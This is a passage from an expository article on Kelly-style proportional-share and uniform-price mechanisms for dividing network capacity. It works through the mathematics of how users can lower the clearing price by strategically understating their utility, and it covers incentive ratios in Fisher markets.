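# Lowering the Shared Price of a Divisible Capacity by Misreporting Utility in Kelly-Style Mechanisms

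## The capacity, the reported curves and the clearing price

An operator often has to split a fixed, divisible capacity, such as the data rate of a network link, among users who value it differently. The operator cannot see those valuations, so one common solution is a market with a single price. Each user reports how much the capacity is worth to them, and the operator finds the clearing price, which is the price per unit at which total demand equals supply. Everyone pays that price for whatever amount they get. In the late 1990s, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly proposed the best-known scheme of this kind, for communication networks.

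The price depends on the reports, so a user may be able to lower it by reporting a false valuation. When the capacity is scarce and the user holds a significant share of it, the user usually comes out ahead by doing this. The gain shrinks with that share and is almost zero for a user who is tiny relative to the whole market.

### The model

There are n users and C units of capacity. User i receives xᵢ units, which are worth Uᵢ(xᵢ) to the user in money. The function Uᵢ rises with xᵢ and is concave, so each further unit adds no more value than the one before it. Its slope, Uᵢ′(xᵢ), is the user's marginal utility, roughly the value of one more unit. The user's payoff is Uᵢ(xᵢ) minus the payment.

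Concavity is a restrictive assumption. Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, points out that it suits file transfers, where more speed is always better, but not telephone calls, which are worthless below some minimum rate and gain nothing above it.

The operator wants to choose the amounts xᵢ that maximize total utility, the sum of all the Uᵢ(xᵢ), while adding up to no more than C. Payments cancel out of this sum because the operator receives what the users pay. Johari justifies maximizing total utility by arguing that if another division had a larger total, the users who gained from switching to it could compensate the losers and still have money left over, so the first division was wasteful. Total utility here measures only monetary value, and he concedes the usual objection that a dollar does not mean the same to people of different incomes.

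### Why one price leads to the best division

Suppose one user's next unit would be worth 7 and another user's last unit is worth only 4. Moving a little capacity from the second to the first raises the total by about 3 per unit moved. In the best division no such move remains. So every user who gets any capacity must have the same marginal utility, which we can call λ, and a user who gets none must value a first unit at λ or less. In symbols:

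- Uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every user with xᵢ > 0
- Uᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every user with xᵢ = 0
- x₁ + … + xₙ = C

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. The formal route to them is to subtract a penalty of λ for each unit by which the users overshoot the capacity, and to maximise

ΣUᵢ(xᵢ) − λ(Σxᵢ − C).

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the capacity constraint. Because the utilities are concave, the conditions are both necessary and sufficient, so any division that satisfies them maximizes total utility.

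Also, only one λ satisfies the conditions. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) prove this by contradiction in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*. If two values did, every user who got capacity at the higher one would get strictly more at the lower one, and the amounts at the lower one would add up to more than C.

The multiplier λ becomes a price when the operator charges λ per unit and lets users buy as much as they like. User i then picks x to maximise Uᵢ(x) − λx, buying until the value of the next unit drops to λ, or buying nothing if even the first unit is worth less than that. This gives the first two KKT conditions. At the right λ, the users' purchases add up to exactly C and this division is optimal, even though the operator hasn't told anyone how much to take.

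The same λ measures how scarce the capacity is, since one more unit of C would raise total utility by about λ. If there were enough capacity for everyone to take all they could use, λ would be zero and misreporting could not lower the price.

### An example with numbers

Most of the later calculations use one example, in which every user has utility U(x) = 10x − x²/2 for up to 10 units. Marginal utility is 10 − x, so the first unit is worth about 10 and the tenth almost nothing. The capacity is 5 units per user, so C = 5n.

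At a price p, a user with this curve wants 10 − p units. Total demand is n(10 − p), which equals the capacity of 5n when p = 5. Truthful reports therefore give each user 5 units at a clearing price of λ = 5. Each user gets a utility of 37.5 and pays 25, for a payoff of 12.5.

With two users, each receiving 5 units, the total utility is 75. If the operator split the 10 units 6 to 4, the total would be 42 + 32 = 74. If capacity were 10 units per user instead of 5, the clearing price would be zero.

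### Reporting a whole curve

The above assumes that the operator knows the users' utility curves. In the first form of the mechanism, each user instead reports an entire concave utility function, which may differ from the true one. The operator maximises the sum of the reported utilities, uses the multiplier λ from that problem as the clearing price, and charges user i the amount λxᵢ.

A user can instead report a demand curve, which gives the quantity they want at each price. For a utility function of this kind, the demand curve contains the same information because it is the inverse of the marginal utility curve. If marginal utility at x units is 10 − x, the user wants 10 − p units at price p. Johari traces bidding with whole demand schedules to the economist Robert Wilson, whose model of auctions for divisible goods others later applied to Treasury auctions.

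The resulting λ is the multiplier for the reported problem. It matches the true value of capacity only if the reports are accurate, at least near the allocated amounts. A user whose true curve is 10 − x but who reports 8 − x will get the amount that would suit a user whose true curve was 8 − x, at a price that the false report helped set.

Johari favors charging every user the same price per unit mainly for a practical reason. The operator can find a single price from total demand alone, without distinguishing one user from another, which matters in a network as large as the Internet. He adds that a uniform price seems to strike people as fair, and that this has helped it spread in electricity markets. Operators can choose other payment rules, some of which make truthful reporting every user's best choice, but users then generally pay different amounts per unit.

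### Naming a single payment

A utility function is an infinite list of numbers, and a user cannot easily send one across a network every time conditions change. In Kelly's version each user i names just one number, a total payment wᵢ. The operator adds up the payments and divides by the capacity to get the price, then gives each user as much as their payment buys:

λ = (w₁ + … + wₙ) / C

xᵢ = wᵢ / λ

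Each user's share of the capacity equals their share of the total money bid. If two users bid 30 and 20 for 10 units, the price is 5 per unit and they get 6 and 4 units. The rule is older than its use in networking. Johari notes that economists have studied it as a raffle in work on charitable fundraising, and that computer scientists have studied it as "proportional share" scheduling of processor time.

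Kelly's mechanism is the curve-reporting mechanism with reports limited to curves of the form wᵢ log x, where wᵢ is the user's bid. The slope of that curve is wᵢ/x, and setting it equal to λ gives Kelly's rule, x = wᵢ/λ. The corresponding demand curve is wᵢ/p, so the user spends wᵢ at any price. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) builds a family of mechanisms this way. Each user's number scales a concave function that the operator has fixed in advance, and the multiplier again serves as the price. The paper also shows that each user's share is the best purchase at that price for someone with the scaled curve. Choosing the logarithm as the fixed function gives Kelly's mechanism.

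No user in the example has a logarithmic utility, so none can report their true utility in full, but each can match its slope at one point. The curve 25 log x and the true utility both have slope 5 at x = 5, so a bid of 25 from every user reproduces the truthful outcome exactly. However, 25 is the right bid only at a price of 5. At a price of 4, a user would want 6 units, which cost 24, but a bid of 25 would buy 6.25. Users therefore have to adjust their bids as they learn the price.

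### Price takers and Kelly's theorem

Kelly introduced the scheme in a 1997 paper on charging and rate control. Users told the network how much they were willing to pay per unit of time, and the network set a price on each link. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analysed two classes of rate control algorithm for large networks. Both generalise a scheme in which senders raise their rates steadily and cut them sharply when they see congestion. In one class the network sends back congestion signals, and in the other it sends explicit rates based on shadow prices, which are multipliers like λ. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan showed that both are stable around an optimum that is proportionally fair, meaning that no reallocation can make the sum of users' percentage changes, weighted by what they pay, greater than zero.

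A price taker is a user who chooses a bid as if it had no effect on the price. Facing a price λ, a price taker chooses wᵢ to maximise Uᵢ(wᵢ/λ) − wᵢ. Kelly proved that there is always a competitive equilibrium, a set of bids and a price such that each bid is the user's best choice at that price and the bids produce that price. The equilibrium price is unique, and the resulting division of the capacity has the largest possible total utility. Kelly's result is a special case of the first welfare theorem, the general result that competitive markets are efficient.

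For a price taker, one more unit of money buys 1/λ units of capacity, worth Uᵢ′(xᵢ)/λ. The user raises the bid until this value falls to 1, which happens when Uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ. A user who bids nothing must have Uᵢ′(0) ≤ λ. The pricing rule makes the amounts add up to C. These are the KKT conditions for the best division, so price takers bid exactly the amounts wᵢ = λxᵢ that support it. Since a best division always exists, so do these bids.

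This works without the operator learning any Uᵢ. Lecture slides from Princeton University present the result as a split of the original problem into two smaller ones, in which each user picks a payment given the price and the network maximises Σwᵢ log xᵢ given the payments. At equilibrium, the two solutions agree and also solve the original problem.

In the example, a price taker who faces a price of 5 bids 25, and the market settles at the truthful outcome.

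### Users who see their effect on the price

The theorem depends on users ignoring something that is true. The price is the sum of the bids divided by C, so a higher bid raises it and a lower bid brings it down. A price-anticipating user takes this into account. If the others bid W in total, such a user chooses wᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ(C·wᵢ / (wᵢ + W)) − wᵢ.

When two users in the example each bid 25, a price taker expects one more unit of money to buy 0.2 units of capacity. It actually buys only about 0.1, because the extra bid also raises the price of the capacity the user already has. The last bit of money in the bid of 25 therefore bought capacity worth less to the user than it cost, and a user who notices this will bid less. With 100 users, one more unit of money buys about 0.198 units, so the price taker's mistake hardly matters.

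Johari gives a more extreme example. Two users compete for one unit of capacity, which is worth α₁ to the first and a smaller amount, α₂, to the second, with value proportional to the amount received. If both are price takers, the first bids α₁ and the second bids nothing. The price is α₁, and the first user gets the whole unit but pays its full value. Because the second user bids nothing, the first could have won the whole unit with a bid of one cent. It bids α₁ only because it believes the price is fixed.

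The size of this effect is the user's price impact, μ, which is how much the clearing price rises when that user takes one more unit. A price taker behaves as if μ were zero. The notation from here on is x for amounts, λ for the clearing price, w for payments in Kelly's mechanism and μ for price impact. Notation differs in the original papers, where Johari and Tsitsiklis write μ for the clearing price and d for the amounts, and Caragiannis and colleagues write θ for the bids.

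Whether price-taking or price-anticipating users are more realistic depends on the market. Johari thinks price taking is plausible when a very large number of end users each want a small share of a network, but much less plausible when a few service providers buy capacity in bulk or a handful of firms compete at one point of an electricity grid. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026), a paper on repeated Kelly auctions, describes price takers as users who are unaware of the allocation rule, but users who know the rule can also ignore their effect on the price when it is close to zero. Johari observes that a price-anticipating user in these mechanisms generally needs only their own bid and the current price to check whether the bid is the best one available.

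Once users account for how their bids affect the price, each user's best bid depends on the others' bids. The natural outcome of this game is a Nash equilibrium, where no user can gain by changing only their own bid. Kelly's theorem no longer guarantees that the resulting division of capacity is the best one.

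## How one user's report moves the price and the allocations

If user i reports a lower marginal utility than before at every amount, and all other users' reported curves stay the same, the clearing price λ for a single shared capacity cannot rise. User i cannot receive more capacity, and no other user can receive less. User i does not necessarily gain, since the lower price usually comes with a smaller amount.

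### Why the price cannot rise

After the lower report, user i appears to want the same amount or less at any given price. Some capacity would be left over at the old price, so the price has to drop until the users together want all of it again. The other users buy more at the lower price, taking up what user i no longer asks for.

The proof compares the old price λ and amounts xⱼ with the new price λ̂ and amounts x̂ⱼ. User i's reported marginal utility changes from mᵢ to m̂ᵢ, which is no higher at any amount. Suppose the price rose, so that λ̂ > λ.

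- Any other user j who gets capacity in the new outcome has marginal utility λ̂ at x̂ⱼ. At xⱼ it was at most λ. Marginal utility never rises with the amount, so xⱼ must be larger than x̂ⱼ.
- If user i gets capacity in the new outcome, then mᵢ(x̂ᵢ) ≥ m̂ᵢ(x̂ᵢ) = λ̂ > λ ≥ mᵢ(xᵢ), so xᵢ is larger than x̂ᵢ.

So everyone who gets capacity at the higher price would have had strictly more of it before. A positive price means the capacity is full, so the new amounts add up to C and the old ones would have to add up to more than C, which is impossible. Johari and Tsitsiklis use the same comparison to prove that λ is unique, and it still works when one of the curves has moved down.

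The allocations follow from the price. The other users' curves are the same as before and the price is no higher, so each of them buys at least as much. If the capacity was full before, user i gets at most what the others leave, which is no more than the old amount. If it was not full, the price was already zero and stays there, and user i asks for no more at a price of zero than before. (If some curves contain straight stretches, a user may be indifferent between several amounts at one price, and the operator has to break such ties the same way both times.)

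The price falls strictly if the curves are strictly concave, the capacity is scarce and user i gets some of it. Gao, Zhao and Shen (2019), in *Network Utility Maximization based on Incentive Mechanism for Truthful Reporting*, prove this for a version of the mechanism in which users don't send curves. Instead, the network announces a price, the users reply with the amounts they want, and the network raises the price if the total exceeds the capacity and lowers it if the total falls short. A user misreports by answering every price as if they had a different utility function. Gao and colleagues consider only misreports that fit some increasing, strictly concave utility. Most other ways of answering would keep the procedure from settling, and answers that fit no such utility would reveal the misreport.

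Lowering a user's reported marginal utility by ε has the same effect on the operator's problem as charging that user alone an extra ε per unit. In a parallel result for road traffic, *Convex Duality in Perturbed Utility Route Choice* (2026) shows that the optimal flow on a link never rises when that link's cost goes up and all other costs stay the same.

### How far the price falls

Suppose user i's reported marginal utility drops by a small ε at every amount, and call the resulting fall in the price δ. Each other user who gets capacity buys more until their marginal utility has also come down by δ. How much more depends on |Uⱼ″|, the steepness of the marginal utility curve at the allocation, and comes to δ/|Uⱼ″|. User i's curve has dropped by ε but the price by only δ, so user i buys (ε − δ)/|Uᵢ″| less. The capacity is still full, so the amount user i gives up equals the amount the others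 take:

(ε − δ)/|Uᵢ″| = Σ δ/|Uⱼ″|, summing over the users other than i.

Solving for δ gives

δ = ε · (1/|Uᵢ″|) / Σⱼ (1/|Uⱼ″|),

where the sum now includes user i and covers everyone who gets capacity. All the curves here are the reported ones.

User j wants 1/|Uⱼ″| extra units when the price drops by one. The fraction of the shift that passes into the price is therefore user i's share of the market's total response to price.

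In the running example every curve has steepness 1, so each of n users has a share of 1/n. If one user reports 9 − x instead of 10 − x, the price drops by 1/n. With two users it drops from 5 to 4.5, since total demand, (9 − p) + (10 − p), equals the capacity of 10 when p = 4.5. With ten users it drops from 5 to 4.9. Because the marginal utilities are straight lines, the formula is exact here, not just an approximation for small shifts.

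| Users | Price if one reports 9 − x | That user's amount | Each other user's amount | Lowest price one user can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 4.99 | 4.01 | 5.01 | 4.95 |

The last column comes from the monotonicity result. The lowest curve a user can report is zero at every amount, which takes them out of the market, so no report can push the price below the level at which the other users would buy the whole capacity. With ten users, the other nine want 9(10 − p) units, which equals the capacity of 50 at a price of about 4.44, and a user who pushes the price down to that level gets nothing.

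When users' marginal utility curves differ, the same shift in a reported curve changes the price more if it comes from the user whose demand responds more to price. For example, if two users share 10 units and have marginal utilities 10 − x and 15 − 2x, truthful reports again give each of them 5 units at a price of 5. The price drops by 2/3 if the first user reports a curve that is lower by 1, but by only 1/3 if the second user does.

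We can also describe user i's options through the residual supply, the capacity left at each price after the others have taken what they demand. With two users in the running example, the rival takes 10 − p of the 10 units, which leaves p units for user i. By choosing a report, the user in effect picks a point on this line, such as 4.5 units at a price of 4.5 or 3 units at a price of 3. The slope of the line, measured as price per unit, is the price impact μ. In general it is

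μ = 1 / Σ (1/|Uⱼ″|), summing over the users other than i.

This is 1 with two users and 1/9 with ten.

### Which part of the report counts

The KKT conditions involve utilities only through their marginal values at the allocated amounts, so adding a constant to the reported utility curve changes neither the price nor the allocations. Lowering the reported marginal utility may also have no effect if the reduction is away from the allocated amount. Suppose one of the two users in the example reports a marginal utility of 7 for the first three units and 10 − x after that. The reported value of any allocation above three units is then 4.5 lower than the true one, but the price is still 5 and each user still gets 5 units, because the reported marginal utility near five units is unchanged.

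Reporting a marginal utility of 15 − 2x instead of 10 − x also leaves the price and the allocations unchanged, because both functions equal 5 at x = 5, as does the slope of 25 log x in Kelly's mechanism.

Scaling the whole utility curve down lowers the price because it reduces marginal utility everywhere. Gao and colleagues give this as their simplest example of a misreport that works. If one of the two users in the example reports 0.8 times the true utility, the price drops from 5 to about 4.44. If both do, the price drops to 4, but the allocation is the same as under truthful reports because it depends only on how the reports compare with each other. The price also depends on their overall level.

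In the mechanisms of Caragiannis and colleagues, a user can only scale their report. The price formula implies that if a user cuts the number they report by 1 percent, the price drops by approximately 1 percent times that user's share of the capacity. A user with a fifth of the capacity lowers the price by about 0.2 percent. This rule holds for the whole family of mechanisms, which includes Kelly's.

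For larger shifts, the sensitivity formula holds only while the same users are getting capacity. If a third user with marginal utility 4.8 − x joins the two-user example, they buy nothing at a price of 5. As user i shifts their reported curve down, the price falls by half of the shift until it reaches 4.8. Below 4.8 the third user also buys, and the price falls by only a third of any further shift. Reporting 9 − x therefore lowers the price to 4.6, compared with 4.5 without the third user.

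### When the price does not fall

Gao and colleagues identify two situations in which a user cannot lower the price. In one, there is more capacity than the users would take for free, so the price is already zero and a lower report only reduces the user's own amount. On a network, this can be true of one link and not another. Johari and Tsitsiklis describe two links of different capacity that every user needs in equal amounts. The larger link never fills, so when users report curves, its price is zero whatever they report.

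In the other situation the user gets nothing. If the price is 5 and a user's first unit is worth 4, the user already has no effect on the price, so reporting a value of 3 changes nothing.

Gao and colleagues assume strictly concave utilities, and without this assumption there is a third exception. Suppose two users share 10 units, one with marginal utility 10 − x and the other valuing every unit at exactly 5. The price is 5 and each user gets 5 units. If the first user reports 9 − x instead, their amount drops to 4 and the rival's rises to 6, but the price stays at 5 because the rival will take any amount at that price. In the formula, the rival's steepness is zero, so their response to price is infinite and the first user's share of the total response is zero. The first user's price impact is therefore also zero, which makes them a price taker.

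The rival in this example has the opposite kind of influence. If they lower their reported value from 5 to 4.5 per unit, the price falls to 4.5 as well. The first user then takes 5.5 units and the rival keeps 4.5.

A linear stretch in a rival's curve keeps the price fixed only until the rival reaches the end of it. If the rival above valued the first 7 units at 5 each and had no use for more, the price would stay at 5 until the first user's demand at that price fell below 3 units. The price could then drop because the rival would buy no more.

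A low enough report can also leave some capacity unused, even if capacity would be scarce under truthful reports. Suppose the two users with marginal utility 10 − x share 15 units instead of 10. Truthful reports give each user 7.5 units at a price of 2.5. If user i reports 5 − x, the reported demands add up to 15 at a price of zero, so user i gets 5 units and the rival gets 10. If user i reports 4 − x, they get 4 units and the rival still takes only 10, since an eleventh unit would be worth nothing to them. One unit is then idle, though user i would value it at more than 5. The formula gives a price of −0.5 here, but the price cannot go below zero.

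The price can be zero, or some capacity can go unused, only when users have a limit beyond which more capacity is worthless to them. Johari and Tsitsiklis assume in their single-link model that more capacity is always worth something, so the price is always positive and the capacity is always full.

### A lower price with nothing given up

The price can fall without user i getting less capacity, unlike in the earlier examples where it fell. Suppose two users with linear utilities share one unit of capacity, which is worth 1 per unit to the high-value user and a < 1 per unit to the low-value user. If both report truthfully, the high-value user gets the whole unit, and the price is 1.

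Now suppose the high-value user reports a slope b between a and 1. This is still the highest reported value, so the operator gives the whole unit to the high-value user, but the price is now b. With a = 0.6, a report of 0.61 cuts the price by 39 percent without reducing the user's allocation. The report can be as close to a as the user likes, but at exactly a the two reports tie and the operator has to choose how to split the unit. Below a, the low-value user gets everything at a price of a, so the high-value user cannot push the price below a.

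Gao and colleagues' proof also covers this case for strictly concave curves. If one user takes the entire capacity both before and after lowering their report, the price drops to the new reported marginal utility. The allocation does not change because no other user would buy capacity at the slightly lower price.

With linear reports, the clearing price is the highest reported slope, and the user who reported it gets all the capacity. This is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Caragiannis and colleagues obtain the same auction as a limit, as the concave function in their mechanism approaches a straight line. In Kelly's mechanism, the high-value user cannot get all the capacity, because any positive bid from the rival buys some of it.

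### Several links

On a network, each link has its own capacity and clearing price. A user whose traffic crosses several links pays the sum of those links' prices for each unit, and buys until marginal utility equals that sum. A lower report can then raise the prices of some links.

Take three links in a row, left, middle and right, with 10 units of capacity each, and four users.

- User 1 needs only the left link and has marginal utility 10 − x.
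- User 2 needs the left and middle links together and has marginal utility 15 − x.
- User 3 needs the middle and right links together and has marginal utility 15 − x.
- User 4 needs only the right link and has marginal utility 10 − x.

With truthful reports, each user gets 5 units and each link has a price of 5. If user 1 instead reports 9 − x, the price falls to 4.25 on the left link, rises to 5.5 on the middle link, and falls to 4.75 on the right link. User 1 leaves some room on the left link, which user 2 wants to fill. But user 2 needs the same amount on the middle link, which was already full, so the price there rises. User 3 then cuts back, which leaves room on the right link and lowers the price there. Users 1 and 3 end up with 4.75 units each, and users 2 and 4 with 5.25 each.

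User 1's report reduces user 3's allocation even though they share no link, so the single-link rule that nobody else's allocation can fall does not carry over to networks. User 1 also has more influence here than on a single link. If the middle link's price had stayed at 5, user 1's report would have cut the left link's price only to 4.5. The rising price on the middle link limits user 2's demand, so user 1 gives up only 0.25 units for a price cut of 0.75.

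Wang (2005), in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control*, derived the general formula. In matrix form, the changes in the link prices are

(R D⁻¹ Rᵀ)⁻¹ R D⁻¹ b.

R is a table with one row per link and one column per user, with a 1 where the user crosses the link and a 0 elsewhere. D is the diagonal matrix of the steepnesses |Uⱼ″|, and b lists how much each user's marginal utility shifts. Wang was studying how the prices and data rates in a network move when a parameter that sets the fairness of the allocation changes everyone's utility a little. The formula also covers a misreport by user i, which is the case where b's only nonzero entry is −ε, for that user. With a single link, the formula reduces to the one above. The general formula holds only as long as the same links stay full.

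Wang differentiated the KKT conditions. *Mechanism Design for Large Scale Network Utility Maximization* (2020) also differentiates the optimality conditions of a network problem, to bound how much a user's payment can change when the user reports the wrong type.

Prices on different links can move in opposite directions because some users need the links together. *Faster Dynamic Auctions via Polymatroid Sum* (2023) gives a condition that rules this out for goods sold in whole units. If every buyer's valuation has the "strong gross substitutes" property, market-clearing prices can't fall when demand rises or rise when demand falls. Roughly, this property means that a higher price for some goods never makes a buyer want less of the others. User 2 violates it, since a higher price on the middle link makes them want less of the left link too.

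*Substitutes, Complements and Ripples in Network Flows* classifies pairs of links similarly for the problem of routing flows at the lowest cost. Two links are complements if every loop through both runs along them in the same direction, and substitutes if every such loop runs along them in opposite directions. Under further conditions on the costs, this classification determines whether a change on one link raises or lowers the optimal flow on the other. The effect shrinks as the links become more weakly connected. The price changes in the three-link example also shrink with distance, from 0.75 on the left link to 0.5 on the middle and 0.25 on the right.

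One part of the single-link result still holds on any network. User i cannot get more capacity by reporting a lower marginal utility. The old allocation maximizes total reported utility under the old reports, and the new allocation maximizes it under the new reports. If we write these facts as inequalities and add them, the other users' utilities cancel, and user i's old reported utility curve minus the new one is at least as large at the old amount as at the new amount. This difference grows with the amount because the new curve has a lower slope everywhere, so the old amount is at least as large as the new one.

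For small shifts, Wang's formula also implies that the total price along user i's route falls, even if other prices rise. If user 2 in the example reports 14 − x, the left link's price falls by 0.25 and the middle link's by 0.5, so user 2 pays 0.75 less per unit. The right link's price rises by 0.25, and user 4 gets less capacity at a higher price per unit.

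## When a lower price is worth the capacity given up

We can find when a lower price is worth a smaller amount by treating the user as a buyer who chooses a point on the residual supply line while the other users' reports stay fixed. The user's payoff at each point is the true utility of the amount minus the amount times its price.

### The best-response condition

Suppose user i takes x units at a price of λ and considers taking slightly more. Each extra unit costs λ, and it also raises the price by μᵢ, the user's price impact, on the x units the user already has. The real cost of an extra unit is therefore λ + μᵢx. The user should take more if the unit is worth more than that and less if it is worth less, so at the best amount

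Uᵢ′(x) = λ + μᵢx.

Here λ is the price at the chosen amount, which is lower than the truthful price.

*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) derives the same condition for auctions in which every winner pays the clearing price, as in US Treasury auctions. The best bid for each unit is the bidder's marginal value minus the price impact times the quantity. They compare the resulting bid curve to a monopolist's marginal revenue curve, which starts at the same point as the demand curve and lies below it at every positive quantity.

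Truthful reporting leads to Uᵢ′(x) = λ, so it satisfies the condition only if μᵢx is zero. This happens if the user gets nothing or cannot affect the price. In every other case, some lower report gives the user a higher payoff than truthful reporting.

A small cut in capacity benefits the user because the saving from the lower price exceeds the loss from having fewer units. Suppose the user takes t units fewer than under truthful reports. The last units were worth only slightly more than their price, so giving them up loses only about |Uᵢ″|t²/2, net of that price. The user also saves μᵢt on each of the x − t units it keeps. For small t, the saving is roughly proportional to t and the loss to t². In the two-user example, a cut of 0.1 units loses 0.005 and saves 0.49.

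If the utilities are quadratic, the net gain from a cut of t is

μᵢxt − (μᵢ + |Uᵢ″|/2)t²,

where x is the truthful allocation. The best cut is t = μᵢx / (|Uᵢ″| + 2μᵢ), which gives a gain of

(xμᵢ)² / (2(|Uᵢ″| + 2μᵢ)).

This is exact as long as the same users keep getting capacity. For other utilities it is an approximation that is most accurate when the cut is small. The best cut is always less than half of the truthful allocation. The gain depends roughly on the square of the price impact, so it drops quickly as users are added. In the running example, it falls from 4.17 with two users to 0.13 with ten.

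### One user shades and the other does not

With two users, both μ and |U″| are 1 and the truthful allocation is 5, so the best cut is 5/3 units.

| | Both truthful | One user shades |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 3.33 |
| Shading user's amount | 5 | 3.33 |
| Truthful rival's amount | 5 | 6.67 |
| Shading user's payoff | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Truthful rival's payoff | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Operator's revenue | 50 | 33.3 |
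| Total utility | 75 | 72.2 |

The truthful rival gains 9.7, more than twice as much as the user who shades, because the rival gets the same price cut without giving up any capacity. Each user would therefore prefer that the other one shade.

Together the users gain 13.9, but the operator loses 16.7. Total utility falls by 2.8 because 1.67 units move from a user who values them at between 5 and 6.67 each to one who values them at between 3.33 and 5.

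### Choosing a false curve

To get this outcome, the user needs to report a marginal utility of 3.33 at 3.33 units. The curves 6.67 − x and 10 − 2x both do this, as does 5 − x/2, which is the curve the user reports by halving their true utility. All three give the same price and allocation if the rival's curve is 10 − x.

They give different results if the user is wrong about the rival. Suppose the rival is instead the one from the earlier example who values every unit at exactly 5. Truthful reports lead to the same outcome with either rival, so a user who sees only that outcome can't tell the two rivals apart. But shading against the second rival gives up capacity without lowering the price.

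| Reported marginal utility | Payoff if the rival's curve is 10 − x | Payoff if the rival values every unit at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 − x (the truth) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 − 2x | 16.7 | 9.4 |
| 6.67 − x | 16.7 | 6.9 |
| 5 − x/2 | 16.7 | 0 |

The user can also choose the curve 10 − 2x without knowing how much the rival wants overall, as long as the user knows how strongly the rival responds to price. The curve equals U′(x) − μx at every amount when μ is 1, so it satisfies the best-response condition wherever it meets the residual supply line. If the rival turns out to have a marginal utility of 12 − x, reporting 10 − 2x still gives the highest possible payoff, 10.67, while 6.67 − x gives 10.5 and the truth gives 8. Bids have the same property in the auctions that Ausubel and colleagues study, where bidders do not know how much will be on sale but their bids remain optimal once they learn the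 supply.

If the market runs repeatedly, a user can estimate μ by lowering the report a little and dividing the drop in the price by the drop in the amount received. In the example, reporting 9 − x lowers both by 0.5, so the estimate is 1. Against the rival who values every unit at 5, the same test leaves the price unchanged, so the estimate is 0. The test works only if the others' reports stay the same between rounds.

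A user can also shade too much. The gain formula is a parabola in t, so the gain returns to zero at twice the best cut, and any larger cut leaves the user worse off than reporting truthfully. In the two-user example, that point is a cut of 3.33 units. If the user reports 2 − x, the price falls to 1, but the user gets only one unit and a payoff of 8.5. A user who overestimates μ also cuts too much. If one of ten users cuts their amount by 1.67 units, which would be best against a single rival, their payoff falls from 12.5 to 11.7.

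### Budgets that users have to spend

In all of these examples, the user wants a lower price because the money saved is worth something to them. Now suppose each user i has a fixed budget Bᵢ for this capacity and any money left over is worthless to them. Every user then spends the whole budget whatever the price, so the price is

λ = (B₁ + … + Bₙ) / C.

Users cannot change this price by misreporting their utility, as long as the reported utility rises with the amount. The outcome is the same as in Kelly's mechanism with payments fixed in advance. If two users have budgets of 25 each and share 10 units, the price is 5 whether they report marginal utilities of 10 − x or 6.67 − x.

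A user could still understate their budget. Reporting 20 instead of 25 lowers the price to 4.5, but the user gets 4.44 units instead of 5, and the 5 in money they keep is worth nothing to them. Truthful reporting is therefore best for every user.

This can hold with many goods too, provided the users don't have to report their valuations. Liu, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, study advertisers who want as much value as possible from many ad slots. Each advertiser has a private budget and a private minimum ratio of value to spending. The platform predicts the valuations, so the advertisers report only these two limits. Liu and colleagues prove that reporting both truthfully is optimal when the platform sets market-clearing prices, and that the revenue is at least half of the most any feasible mechanism could raise.

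### Several goods

Buyers again gain from misreporting when they have fixed budgets, several goods are for sale and the operator relies on reported utilities. Economists call this setting a Fisher market. Buyers report their utilities and budgets, and the operator finds a price for each good at which the buyers spend everything and the goods sell out. For the standard utility functions, the allocation maximises ΣBᵢ log uᵢ, where Bᵢ is buyer i's budget and uᵢ is their reported utility, and the prices are the multipliers on the supply constraints. With a single good, this is the problem the network solves in Kelly's mechanism.

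The buyers' total spending is fixed, so a buyer can lower the price of one good only by raising the price of another. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one unit each of two goods and two buyers with budgets of 0.5 each. The first buyer's utility is x^¼ · y^¾ and the second's is x^¾ · y^¼, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods the buyer gets. With these Cobb–Douglas utilities, each buyer spends a fixed fraction of the budget on each good, equal to its exponent. If both report truthfully, both prices are 0.5, and the first buyer gets a quarter of the first good and three quarters of the second, for a utility of 0.570.

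If the first buyer instead reports exponents of ½ and ½, the price of the first good rises to 0.625 and the price of the second falls to 0.375. The buyer spends a third less on the second good but gets only a ninth less of it, because most of the money spent on it was theirs. Spending the difference on the first good raises their share of it from 0.25 to 0.4, and their true utility rises to about 0.586. The best report in this example has exponents of 5/12 and 7/12 and raises the buyer's utility by just under 4 percent over truthful reporting.

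The rival's utility falls from 0.570 to 0.518 when the first buyer reports equal exponents. In the one-capacity example, the truthful rival gained from the other buyer's shading, at the operator's expense. Here the operator collects the same amount either way, and the rival pays more for the good they care about most.

### How much a buyer can gain

Chen and colleagues measure the incentive to misreport with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a buyer can raise their true utility by doing so, taken over all possible true utilities, budgets and reports by the others. A ratio of 1 means the mechanism is strategy-proof.

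If users value the money they keep, as in the earlier examples, this ratio has no upper limit. Suppose a user who values every unit at 5 shares 10 units with a rival whose marginal utility is 10 − x. If both report truthfully, the price is 5 and the user's payoff is zero. If the user instead reports a value of 2.5 per unit, they get 2.5 units at 2.5 each and a payoff of 6.25.

Fisher markets do have limits for several standard kinds of utility:

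| Utility | What the buyer wants | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Goods that replace each other at fixed rates | 2 |
| Leontief | Goods in fixed proportions | 2 |
| Cobb–Douglas | To spend a fixed fraction of the budget on each good | e^(1/e) ≈ 1.445 |

All three bounds are tight, meaning that some markets come arbitrarily close to them. *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets* (2012) had already established the linear and Cobb–Douglas bounds. The bound of 2 for linear utilities also holds for all utilities with the gross substitutes property, which user 2's utility lacked in the three-link example.

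The proof for gross substitutes compares the costs of the buyer's new and old bundles at the old prices.

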